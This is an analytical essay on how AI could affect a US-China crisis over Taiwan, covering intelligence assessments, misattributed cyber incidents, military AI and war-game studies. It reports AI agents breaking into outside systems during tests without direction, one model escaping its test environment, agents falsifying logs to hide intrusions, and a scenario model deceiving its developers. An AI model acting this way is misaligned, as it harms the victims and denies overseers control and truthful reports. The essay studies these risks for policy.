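In March 2026 the US intelligence agencies judged that China had no plans for an invasion of Taiwan in 2027 and had set no date for unification, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026). They expect Beijing to keep seeking the conditions for unification short of conflict, and they wrote that Chinese officials see an amphibious invasion as very difficult and likely to fail, particularly if the United States intervenes. The Star's *US says mainland China not planning to attack Taiwan in 2027* (2026) describes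 the assessment as an apparent retreat from the Pentagon's view, as Trump was taking a softer line on China. The two views are compatible, though, because a government can order its army to be ready for a war it doesn't plan to start. The published version of the assessment didn't include its reasoning, so outsiders can't judge how strong the evidence was.

The same agencies said a war over Taiwan would disrupt technology supply chains and have "significant and costly consequences" for the United States and the world, even without American involvement, according to Taipei Times (2026).

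The USCC was more worried in its annual report of 18 November 2026. It considers the next 24 months critical and sees a growing risk of quarantine or blockade, according to UDN's *九合一選舉前美國報告示警 兩岸關係進入關鍵24個月* (2026). Xi will probably have stronger armed forces in 2028, but he may have less confidence in political and economic pressure. The commission's chairman, Randall Schriver, pointed to Taiwan's local elections on 28 November and to the presidential election of 2028, which the ruling party could win for a fourth time in a row. These political and military reasons would apply even without AI.

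When he met Trump in Beijing in May 2026, Xi called Taiwan "the most important issue" between the two countries and warned that mishandling it could lead to "clashes and even conflicts". Afterwards Trump warned Taiwan not to seek formal independence, said he had made no commitment to Xi, and refused to say whether the United States would defend the island, according to Dnews' *Τραμπ*. He had also said he would discuss arms sales to Taiwan with Xi, although Washington insists that it doesn't consult Beijing about them, according to Expansión's *Taiwán defiende ser una nación "independiente" tras la advertencia de Trump* (2026). Taiwan's government stressed that American officials had repeatedly said US policy was unchanged.

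Chinese officials later urged Washington to oppose Taiwanese independence rather than merely not support it. When the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump kept to the older wording, that the United States does not support independence, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* notes that the White House had not yet published its own account. Xi told Trump to do the "right thing" on Taiwan and called for cooperation to keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026). A week earlier, Xi had called unification a historic mission that China sought to achieve peacefully, 24tv.ua's *Трамп заявил, что США не поддерживают "независимость Тайваня"* (2026) reports.

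In these accounts, Xi describes Taiwan as a question of sovereignty and never connects it with chips. This is only weak evidence that politics matters more to him than chips, because a leader who saw the island as a way to slow American AI would be unlikely to tell the American president. Trump's statements leave more room for miscalculation. The USCC warned that his delays in selling arms to Taiwan could weaken deterrence, according to Jiji Press's *中国、対日圧力を多角化* (2026). If Chinese leaders concluded that he would bargain over the island, they might try a quarantine and then discover that Washington valued TSMC's factories more than he had suggested.

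## Could an accident or a misread AI incident start a crisis?

A standoff over Taiwan could also become a war through events that neither government ordered. An AI agent (a model that acts on its own to complete a task) might break into a foreign network that nobody told it to enter. A government might blame a deliberate cyberattack on the wrong country. Or automated military systems might react to each other before officers could judge what was happening.

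### AI agents that left their tests

On 10 July 2026, agents run by OpenAI began breaking into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and the agents looked elsewhere for answers to problems they couldn't solve. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). No human had directed them to. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent was mapping out what it could do and "wasn't trying to break things".

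Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm only on 19 July, and the company told Hugging Face and the public two days later. OpenAI realised it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned they had already been cancelled (Willison 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

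Similar behaviour had begun in OpenAI's research systems in May. One team noticed some of it, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't know what it meant. OpenAI later asked two AI research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to independently analyse only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account of the missed warnings therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

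An OpenAI agent had also entered an Australian government portal for health data in June. OpenAI discovered the intrusion in August and told the Australian government in September, according to Channel 4 News' *Comparing 2026 AI race to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis*, which calls it the first time AI agents had hacked a foreign government. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese phoned OpenAI's chief executive to complain. As an American ally, Australia had little reason to suspect that Washington was responsible.

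After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic checked its records. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during tests, starting in April. Meta also said that one of its models had attacked an outside target. Chinese models may be just as hard to contain, since researchers at Frontier Security, an American firm, said that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had escaped from an isolated test environment. American developers disclosed all the known break-ins, so Chinese ones may have gone unreported.

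| Incident | First intrusion | Developer found out | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents in Hugging Face | 10 July 2026 | 20 July | 21 July, to the company and the public |
| OpenAI agent in an Australian portal | June 2026 | August | September, to the Australian government |
| Claude models in three organisations | April 2026 | July | 30 July, to the public |

The developers took between ten days and about three months to learn what their own agents had done, and a military crisis could be over in less time.

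OpenAI's agents went to AI platforms because they might find answers to AI tests there. The next foreign victim could therefore be an AI company. If American AI agents damaged a Chinese laboratory's systems, Beijing might mistake the damage for the kind of sabotage that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction involves.

### Blaming the wrong attacker

In November 2025 Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to spy on about 30 organisations worldwide. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, according to State of AI's *When Does an AI Attack Become a Diplomatic Incident?*. Anthropic had detected the campaign two months earlier and said it had warned the victims and the authorities before going public. It published little evidence for outsiders to check who was responsible. Neither NATO nor the United Nations held an emergency debate about the campaign, which suggests that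 governments treat spying with AI much like other spying.

Anthropic said Chinese operators carried out the attack using Claude, an American model, so a victim who recognised Claude's work might have suspected the United States. Anthropic could look up which accounts gave the instructions, but nobody can do that when an open-weight model runs on an attacker's own computer. If a criminal gang used Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, against an American hospital, it might leave traces pointing to China.

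Many Americans would quickly believe those traces. Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem* quotes Stella Biderman, who runs the AI research group EleutherAI, on the Hugging Face break-in: "If this was a Chinese model, it would be considered an act of cyberwarfare." It also describes a hypothetical attack in which a group without government backing uses an American AI agent to take down part of the power grid in the US, where there are many influential China hawks.

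In a crisis, officials tend to suspect whichever country is already the enemy. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, intruders got into hundreds of American military computers, and Pentagon officials suspected Baghdad. Within weeks, investigators traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli. Attackers can also plant false clues. The malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics contained code that pointed to North Korea, but US prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers. AI could make such imitation easier, though it could also help investigators detect it.

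### An American agent in a Chinese network

In a hypothetical scenario, China has begun a coast guard quarantine of Taiwan while an American company is testing an unreleased AI model. One of the model's agents gets into the network of an electricity company in Fujian, the Chinese province opposite the island. The electricity company's grid supplies several naval bases. Three days later, its engineers discover that an intruder connecting from American cloud servers has collected passwords and mapped the systems that control the grid.

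Chinese investigators would struggle to tell an AI agent looking for test answers from a military unit preparing a blackout, since either might begin by mapping the network. They would confront Washington, which would truthfully deny ordering an attack. If the developer took ten days to discover what its agent had done, as OpenAI did, the US government would repeat that denial for a week before learning that the intruder was an American AI agent. OpenAI found out partly by talking to the victim, but an American laboratory would find it very hard to contact a Chinese power company during a naval standoff.

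Beijing might not believe the corrected story. In a hypothetical case, Chinese officials think there is a 90 percent chance that the intrusion was deliberate. They assume that Washington would always admit to a real accident, but would also claim an accident in half of all deliberate operations. Hearing the claim should lower their estimate only to 82 percent. Their estimate should fall to 31 percent if Washington also handed over detailed records of the agent's actions, and they thought it could back a false claim with fake records in only one of every 20 deliberate operations.

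But American officials might not want to hand over the records, because the records would show China what an unreleased model can do and which software flaws it used. China might not believe the records anyway. OpenAI's agents falsified logs to try to hide what they had done to Hugging Face, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. Beijing also knows that the Pentagon uses American companies' models, so it could take the story of a private test gone wrong as an excuse.

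The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The channel for AI incidents that both agreed to set up in September 2026 would let them exchange explanations faster, but it would not give either a way to prove that its explanation was true.

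War would still be unlikely. China could disconnect the network, publish what it had found and break into an American network in return. The danger would grow if the agent caused a blackout that killed people, because Chinese leaders would face pressure to respond before the developer had finished investigating. An intrusion into a missile unit's communications would be even more dangerous, because Beijing might see it as a threat to its nuclear forces.

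Discovering an intrusion late sometimes prevents a crisis. Australia seems to have learned of the June intrusion only when OpenAI reported it in September. If China learned of an intrusion three months late, any standoff at the time of the intrusion might be over, and officials could investigate calmly.

### Surveillance, targeting and nuclear warning

AI affects military decisions well before anyone fires a weapon. Surveillance software searches satellite images and ship and aircraft signals for moving forces. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that the Chinese company MizarVision says it used AI and open data to locate American weapons in the Middle East before the 2026 war with Iran, and to expose how US carrier groups refuel. The company doesn't disclose its data sources, so its claims are hard to check. But if such tracking works even roughly, it makes ships easier to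 target and gives their commanders a reason to fire first.

Targeting software sorts possible targets and suggests which to strike. American forces used AI to pick thousands of targets but missed a note that one of them was a school, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades, which leaves fewer people able to catch a mistake.

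Decision support means using AI to summarise information and advise commanders. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an analyst asked a chatbot what a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying. The chatbot combined secret and public information and answered, falsely, that the cargo was parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this answer into a standard American intelligence report. The CNN reporters Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

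The U.S. military nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a mistaken report written by a chatbot, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Boarding teams were getting ready and military aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely and called off the operation. The report looked like any other, so commanders had no reason to suspect that a chatbot had written it. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before.

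These sources were anonymous, and the Pentagon did not comment. One of them said the error "almost started a war", which is probably too strong. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. The US Navy followed it for weeks, inspectors found none, and China was furious, but no fighting followed. An armed boarding during a war would have been more dangerous, especially if the crew had resisted. Biddle (2026) argues in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the public worries about rogue AI while ignoring this more concrete danger. He is right that the ship incident did not require anyone to lose control of an AI system.

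Nuclear warning leaves the least time for checking. Satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, radars track the missile, and officers judge whether the attack is real. AI could sort these signals faster. In September 1983 a Soviet system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles. An officer might find it harder to dismiss a false alarm if an AI system had also confirmed the attack.

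In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This does not rule out AI in the systems that inform the decision. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute sees signs that both countries are integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems.

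Automated systems could also provoke each other. BOL News explains that if one country's defensive AI responded automatically to suspicious activity, the other might mistake the response for an intentional attack and retaliate before officials understood what had happened. Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University warn that governments may have only minutes to judge whether an AI operation against a nuclear command network was an attack.

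Speed causes mistakes even without AI. In December 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* mistook two American fighter jets over the Red Sea for threats. They fired at both within about a minute and hit one, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets*. A legal officer elsewhere in the strike group noticed that a supposed cruise missile was marked as a friendly aircraft, but too late. A good AI system might have noticed the marking sooner, but it might also have fired sooner.

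### Military AI policy in Washington and Beijing

The Pentagon wants its forces to use much more AI. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released an "Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy" that promised to "unleash experimentation" and "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". The strategy aims to give leading American models to three million military and civilian staff, including those who handle secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*.

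More than 1.3 million people had used the Pentagon's AI platform, GenAI.mil, and sent it tens of millions of prompts in five months, according to TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*. Even if only one prompt in a million led to a false report like the one about the Chinese ship, 20 million prompts would lead to 20 such reports.

American rules do not require a person to approve every shot. Under a 2023 Pentagon directive, autonomous weapons should allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and commanders decide what is appropriate. Models are also hard to withdraw once forces rely on them. American forces used Anthropic's tools in a major air attack on Iran within hours of President Trump ordering the government to stop using them, according to The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026).

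China's armed forces have a similar ambition, which they call "intelligentized" warfare. Chinese doctrine describes three stages of military modernisation: mechanised forces, forces linked by information networks, and forces that use AI throughout. According to CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023), Beijing hopes the last stage will give it an edge over the United States and help it build a "world-class military" by mid-century. CNAS was uncertain whether China could overcome the obstacles. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in 2026 that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, citing American and Israeli strikes on Iran as evidence.

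Xi has also called for AI to stay under human control, which could mean that an officer approves each target or, more loosely, that an officer switches on a system and can switch it off again. Jiang wants the two governments to agree on a definition so that they can't use the same words to justify different levels of automation.

The public knows much less about how Chinese forces use AI day to day. CNN could report the chatbot's mistake because American officials talked to its reporters. If a Chinese unit had made a similar mistake about an American ship, the public would probably not have heard of it.

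### Does close competition shorten testing?

A country with a narrow lead has a reason to hurry. In August 2026, a Pentagon official said the department had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini model within four days of its commercial release (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). When more than 1,300 AI workers called for slower development, people in the Trump administration responded by asking, "What about China?" They feared losing a lead they estimated at about six months.

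Google had tested the model before releasing it, so four days does not prove carelessness. But those tests were unlikely to show how the model would handle secret intelligence, and four days leaves little time to find out. Military organisations also check AI output in different ways, and CNN's sources said no joint guidelines exist for catching AI mistakes in choosing targets.

Developers have also skipped precautions. After the security problem in early July, OpenAI resumed its tests within days, before it understood what its agents had been doing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several earlier warning signs. This may have had more to do with poor communication inside OpenAI than with fear of China, and an American AI company's closest rivals are usually other American companies.

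After the incident, OpenAI also locked away the model mainly responsible and delayed some of its training, even though this meant losing time to both American and Chinese competitors.

Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, gives a reason competition could also reward caution. Jackson expects AI accidents to become normal, because people are adding unpredictable agents to complicated systems in which one failure quickly causes another. A country that handled these accidents well could eventually overtake one that reached advanced AI first but was repeatedly set back by its mistakes. That would encourage testing if governments planned years ahead, but a president who expected the race to end within months would have little reason to test.

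There is good evidence that American testing is sometimes quick and uneven, and officials openly cite China as a reason not to slow down. It is harder to show that the rivalry caused any particular accident. Nobody has said publicly which chatbot misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo, or whether more testing would have caught the fault.

### Why accidents seldom become wars

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in 1973 that no war has been truly accidental, because governments choose whether to fight. Two incidents between the United States and China support his argument, since neither led to war. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The US government said its planners had confused the embassy with another building, but many Chinese people never believed it. In 2001 an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided, and the fighter's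 pilot died. China held the American crew for 11 days and released them after the United States sent a letter expressing regret.

In both cases, leaders had days to calm down and negotiate. Automated systems could leave them only minutes, so these precedents are less reassuring about missile warning or cyber exchanges than about an ordinary intrusion.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* attributes the danger to human decisions. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, worry that today's AI makes those decisions worse by amplifying people's blind spots, speeding up escalation and overwhelming leaders with information. The Chinese ship incident gives each view some support, because the analyst trusted a chatbot too much but other officials caught the mistake.

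AI might also catch such mistakes. A second system could have compared the report on the ship with the original cargo records. AI also helps defenders investigate break-ins. Sherman (2026) describes in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* how a Chinese open model helped Hugging Face respond to the American agents. Until 2025, most cybersecurity professionals thought AI was helping defenders more than attackers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning* suggests this was changing.

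Better attribution would prevent a wrong accusation only if the accuser trusted the analysis. Beijing would not be persuaded by an American AI system's finding that Washington was not behind an attack. Independent review and audit logs would help more. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends both for AI used in cyber operations or near nuclear systems.

An accident would be most dangerous if one government already had reasons to fight. Many Americans already wanted Spain out of Cuba when the American battleship *Maine* exploded in Havana harbour in February 1898. Newspapers blamed Spain, and the explosion made it much harder for President McKinley to resist those Americans. About ten weeks later the two countries were at war. A 1976 US Navy study concluded that the probable cause was a fire in the ship's own coal bunker. A blackout in Fujian could likewise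 make it harder for a Chinese leader to resist generals who already wanted to stop American AI or take Taiwan.

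## What happens in published scenarios and war games?

The United States and China have not yet had a crisis over advanced AI, so researchers have to imagine one. Some write scenarios, which are stories about the future based on stated assumptions. Others run war games, in which players make decisions for governments and deal with the results.

In most published scenarios where China stays close behind the United States, the two countries never fight. War is more common in scenarios where one country is about to dominate the other. But the writers chose these endings, so the pattern is better evidence of what informed people expect than of what would happen.

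### Scenarios with two near-equal powers

Cass-Beggs and da Mota combined three uncertainties: how fast AI improves (five possibilities), whether people can control it (two), and how many developers share the lead (three). They wrote up five of the 30 combinations, favouring extreme ones that governments tend to neglect. About 30 officials, AI researchers and industry representatives discussed the five scenarios in Ottawa in March 2025.

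In "Hypercompetition", the United States and China both have superintelligence by 2030, and people can control it. A state with superintelligence is practically all-powerful against one without it, so it matters that neither country gets there alone. Cass-Beggs and da Mota give three reasons for the tie: both countries had enough chips, energy, data and talent; hackers stole model weights and designs; and nobody was confident enough in their own lead to risk attacking a competitor.

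The story can then end in a stable duopoly or a catastrophic war. But we can't learn from it whether a country slightly behind would attack before its rival finished, because Cass-Beggs and da Mota assume that nobody did.

In another version, five companies control the superintelligences: two American, two Chinese and one from a third country. The companies are strong enough to influence their governments, or to use the armed forces against one another. An understanding between Washington and Beijing would have little effect, since neither government would be fully in charge.

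Workshop participants compared the contest between two governments to the Cold War. They expected heavy cyberattacks and conflicts over chips and other supplies, and some thought the leading country might annex territory. They also worried that a government might strike first because it had misjudged which side was stronger. Most accepted export controls as necessary but thought careless use would worsen tensions.

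Participants worried more about nuclear war when they discussed "Hyperpower", in which only the United States has superintelligence. Several called nuclear confrontation the "first and main risk". One thought a rival might attack before the gap became too big, while others thought the United States might use its advantage to eliminate its enemies. They also discussed whether the leader might pretend to destroy its superintelligence under an agreement and continue in secret. These impressions come from separate discussions, but they suggest that participants feared a growing gap more than a tie.

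Cass-Beggs and da Mota consider it highly unrealistic that people could learn to control superintelligence by 2030. They included scenarios in which this happens because some companies and policymakers are counting on it.

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) describes a less extreme rivalry called "Cold War 2". It defines AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task people can. In this scenario, AGI remains so expensive that only large companies and states can build it. The United States and China each try to deny the other chips and research, but both attempts fail, and the two countries end up with roughly equivalent AGI.

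In one scenario, the United States has lost its clear economic and military edge. It competes with China over Taiwan and the South China Sea using drones, unmanned ships and cyber weapons, and the two countries have little room to cooperate on safety. Many people fear that the new weapons will cause an accidental war, but the scenario ends without open war between the two countries.

Neither country is ahead in the "Cold War 2" scenario, but Pavel and colleagues classify it as a future that favours America's adversaries because they measure each country's gains against its position before AGI. An American official could therefore see parity as a defeat, while a Chinese official could see it as an overdue correction.

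Of the eight scenarios by Pavel and colleagues, only "Mushroom Cloud Computing" is labelled as a war. In it, a single actor leads and the war halts AI development. A single actor also leads in "The New '90s", but without a war. American AGI arrives more than a year before anyone else's, and the United States dominates the world much as it did after the Soviet collapse. Pavel and colleagues assume that its adversaries become too weak to challenge it, but a nuclear-armed China that saw this coming might act before it became that weak.

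In another scenario, the United States and its allies pull ahead of China more gradually, and the military balance holds, partly because AI helps defenders as much as attackers.

### AI 2027 and other futures

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of a narrow American lead, in April 2025. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its AI research while its Chinese competitor, DeepCent, follows about six months behind with far less compute. Early in 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of one of OpenBrain's best models. The president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent in return, but they do little damage, and both countries move forces around Taiwan.

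That autumn, OpenBrain's researchers find evidence that their newest model is deceiving them. China is only a couple of months behind, so the United States could lose its lead if OpenBrain pauses. In one ending, a committee of officials and executives votes to continue. Each country gives its AI more and more control over industry and weapons, and the two AIs negotiate a peace that serves their own goals. In 2030, the system the deal produces kills nearly everyone.

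In the other ending, the committee votes to slow down. The government pools the compute of several American companies to protect the lead, and OpenBrain builds a system it can control. The two countries then make a deal. But China's AI, which its makers do not control, secretly helps the Americans bring down the Chinese government.

The United States and China avoid a major war in both endings. The narrow lead is harmful because it makes people afraid to pause, as in the formal race models. China's restraint also fits the argument that a follower that hopes to catch up has little reason to attack.

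In "The Plateau", a much calmer scenario from *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), AI never becomes powerful enough to fight over. Developers run short of good training data, and AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them. Between early 2026 and mid-2027, defence analysts conclude that AI won't provide a decisive military edge. Talk of an AI arms race fades, even though the trade war between the United States and China continues.

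In "The Plateau", the outcome depends on one company's enormous training run in 2027. If the run disappoints, investors lose interest and AI becomes an ordinary tool. If it succeeds, a competitor soon publishes a similar model, and hackers remove its safeguards. Attackers then compromise thousands of American servers, and the effort to contain the breach causes billions of dollars in damage. Governments often ignore attacks that hit their rivals, but they do not go to war.

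Özcan and colleagues also describe a scenario in which a chip shortage keeps China well behind the United States. A few American companies dominate AI in this scenario, and in one of its two possible endings they are too powerful for governments to challenge.

The essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* sorts possible futures into eight worlds without telling a story about each. The worlds differ in whether AI reaches superintelligence or levels off, whether followers can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is really racing. A narrow lead is most likely in the worlds where China races and copying is easy.

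In 2023, the UK Government Office for Science wrote five scenarios for 2030. It treated international relations as one of five major uncertainties, but the scenarios are mostly about unsafe systems, misuse and lost jobs rather than war between the United States and China.

### The assumption that separates war from peace

The assumption that most often separates war from peace is whether one country could soon dominate the other.

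| Scenario | Gap between the leaders | Could one side soon dominate? | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypercompetition, between governments | Almost none | Yes, until a balance forms | Stable balance or catastrophic war |
| Hyperpower | Large and growing | Yes | Possible global tyranny; participants feared nuclear strikes |
| Cold War 2 | Almost none | No | Tense rivalry without war |
| Mushroom Cloud Computing | One actor leads | Yes | War |
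| The New '90s | More than a year | Yes | American dominance without war |
| The Plateau | Not decisive | No | Trade war and hacking, but no armed conflict |
| *AI 2027*, both endings | Months | Yes | No major war between the two countries |

There is no war in the two scenarios where neither country could soon dominate. Where one could, the endings vary widely, so the prospect of domination seems to make war possible but not certain. The size of the lead is a poorer guide to risk, because "Cold War 2" and "Hypercompetition" both have narrow leads but different risks.

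This fits the theory that states fight because they fear future weakness, but it isn't independent confirmation. Many people who write about AI and war know the theory and may have built it into their stories. A writer who agreed with Fearon that AI cannot overcome nuclear deterrence would probably answer "no" in every row.

### Games with human players

In the role-playing game *Intelligence Rising*, players act for governments and AI companies, choosing policies and research projects as the years pass. Facilitators ran it 43 times over four years and saw AI disrupt world politics well before anyone had built a radically transformative system. In the games, governments kept responding to AI systems that companies were already working to replace.

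Rivals in these games often reached agreements but had trouble making them last. Weak cybersecurity meant a player could steal what a competitor had spent years developing. Good outcomes nearly always required cooperation between players who had strong reasons to compete. These findings rest on the facilitators' experience, and the rules may have rewarded cooperation more than the real world would. The findings show which problems recur in the game, but not how often a narrow lead would cause a war.

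RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI says it has run "hundreds of immersive simulations". In the "Two Moonshots" exercise, China launches a huge AI programme, and an American company then claims to have built AGI. Predd and colleagues found that participants' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had to act, which in turn depended on how each participant defined AGI.

In another exercise, which RAND ran four times, players acted as the president's top security advisers after rogue AI agents had launched a global cyberattack. According to RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, one of their main needs was to establish who or what was responsible, so that they could shape the international response. The real break-in at Hugging Face was much smaller, but responsibility for it was also hard to establish.

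*How AI could make wars go nuclear* is an account of an autumn 2025 war game at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, by a participant who played a high-ranking Chinese general. The Chinese team thought it was being cautious. A few days later in the game, an AI-enabled system malfunctioned, fired on an American vessel and killed several soldiers. American ships began joint patrols with Taiwan's navy, and Chinese intelligence reported that the US president was close to declaring an alliance with the island.

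This game brought the two sides to the brink of war, but the organisers scripted the malfunction, so the game can't show how often such malfunctions happen. It is more useful for seeing how a government that meant to be careful might have to deal with an accident and an angry American public at the same time. The American response also touched on Taiwan's status, which made it harder for the Chinese side to treat the accident as a technical fault.

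An earlier study by Schneider and two colleagues comes closer to an experiment. They had 580 people play different versions of a crisis between two nuclear-armed states. In some versions, a team knew that its own nuclear command system might be open to cyberattack. In others, it had a way to break into the enemy's system. The researchers compared the versions to see how each condition changed behaviour.

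Teams that feared for their own command systems did not rush to use nuclear weapons first, but fear gradually made them more inclined to automate their nuclear forces or let junior commanders decide when to launch. Teams that had access to the enemy's command system were more worrying, because overconfidence in that access encouraged them to plan aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces.

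These results suggest that a small AI lead could be dangerous because it makes the leading country more confident, as well as making its rival afraid. An American president who believed that a new model had gained access to China's command network might approve a riskier plan, even if the access would not last. But the study was about cyber weapons rather than AI, and its players were not heads of government.

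### Games with language models

Researchers can also have language models play against each other, which is cheaper than gathering officials. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, including Schneider, published an early study of this kind in 2024. In each game, copies of the same model controlled eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Some games began peacefully, and others with an invasion or a cyberattack.

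"Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making" (2024) reports that all five models it tested in simulated war games escalated at times, in ways that were hard to predict. Some began arms races, and a few runs ended in the use of nuclear weapons. The worst results came from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions or behave safely. Governments would be unlikely to use such a model for advice, but its results show that a model's behaviour in a crisis depends on how its developer trained it.

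In 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested three newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games, each between two fictional nuclear powers. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the game sometimes made an action more severe than the model had chosen.

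At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. These are smaller weapons meant for use against military forces rather than cities. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model gave in to its opponent, even when it was losing badly, though models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats led to counter-threats more often than to concessions.

GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive as an announced deadline approached. If people behave similarly, a government that thinks its AI lead will soon disappear could be more dangerous than one that expects a long competition.

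It is unclear whether people behave similarly. The models may have treated nuclear war as part of a story, and listing nuclear weapons among the options may have made the models more likely to use them. Payne's games also involved only two hostile states, with no third party to mediate. By late 2026, newer models had replaced the ones he tested.

In 2024, Max Lamparth, Schneider and colleagues ran the best direct comparison between models and people, giving 214 national security experts and language models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices resembled the experts' overall but differed on specific actions, including how much violence to use. When the researchers asked the models to act out a debate among advisers, the advisers agreed far too easily. Describing the advisers as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference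 to their choices.

A language model is therefore a poor substitute for a divided cabinet, and Payne's results are more useful as a warning about AI advisers. An official who asks a model for options could receive a confident case for escalation. The official could still reject it, but Payne's study did not test whether people would.

### How far to trust the results

Scenarios are good for finding gaps in a plan. *AI 2027* is written month by month, so it had to specify how a theft would happen and who would vote on a pause. Readers who find one of these steps implausible can say which one and why. But each added detail makes the whole story less likely, even though it also makes the story more vivid.

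The number of scenarios that end in war can't be used to estimate the probability of war. Pavel and colleagues describe eight futures, one of which includes a war, but they looked for extreme outcomes rather than probable ones. The Centre for Future Generations, which published the scenarios by Özcan and colleagues, likewise chose those it thought most relevant to policymaking. Few people would commission a report about a quiet future in which the two countries muddle through, even though that future might be the most probable.

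Comparing scenarios with later events is a better test. *AI 2027* put China about six months behind in 2026, close to most estimates from late that year. But Chinese companies seem to have stayed close through distillation, and no theft like the one in the story is publicly known. "The Plateau" described progress slowing further by late 2026, but the best models were still improving quickly then, which makes it a less useful guide to the near future. An accurate early chapter doesn't make the ending of *AI 2027* likely, because the AI systems in its later chapters don't exist yet.

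The choice of participants also affects the results. Pavel and colleagues interviewed 26 people, mainly AI experts, and acknowledge that this may have led them to emphasize technical questions over others. In the Ottawa workshop, some participants said a future in which only China had superintelligence was "the worst thing that could possibly happen", and the group identified no benefits to it. Canada is an American ally, and participants in Beijing might well have said the same about an American monopoly. When Americans play Chinese generals in war games, their decisions may also reflect what Americans fear more than what China plans to do.

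Players also know that nobody will die. That could make them reckless, because losing a game does them no harm, or cautious, because colleagues are watching and they don't want to be known for starting a nuclear war. Real leaders can lose power or be killed, and they may have been dealing with their counterpart for months. We can't adjust the score to correct for this, since we don't know which effect is larger.

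A small number of games can also be misleading. Even if half of all crises of a certain kind led to war, four games would all end peacefully one time in 16. Running a thousand games with a language model is easy, but it would only show more precisely how that model behaves under those rules.

War games are more informative when researchers change one assumption at a time. In 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published the results of 24 runs of a game simulating a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The invasion failed in most runs, but the United States and its allies lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. Varying the assumptions showed that American access to bases in Japan was essential. The game began with the invasion and left out nuclear weapons, so it could not show whether China would attack or how far the war would escalate.

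Girven, who works on RAND's exercises, says they bring structured feedback to a field that is still largely speculative. That seems fair as far as training goes, since an official who has argued in an exercise about whom to blame for an AI attack may ask for the right evidence sooner in a real one.

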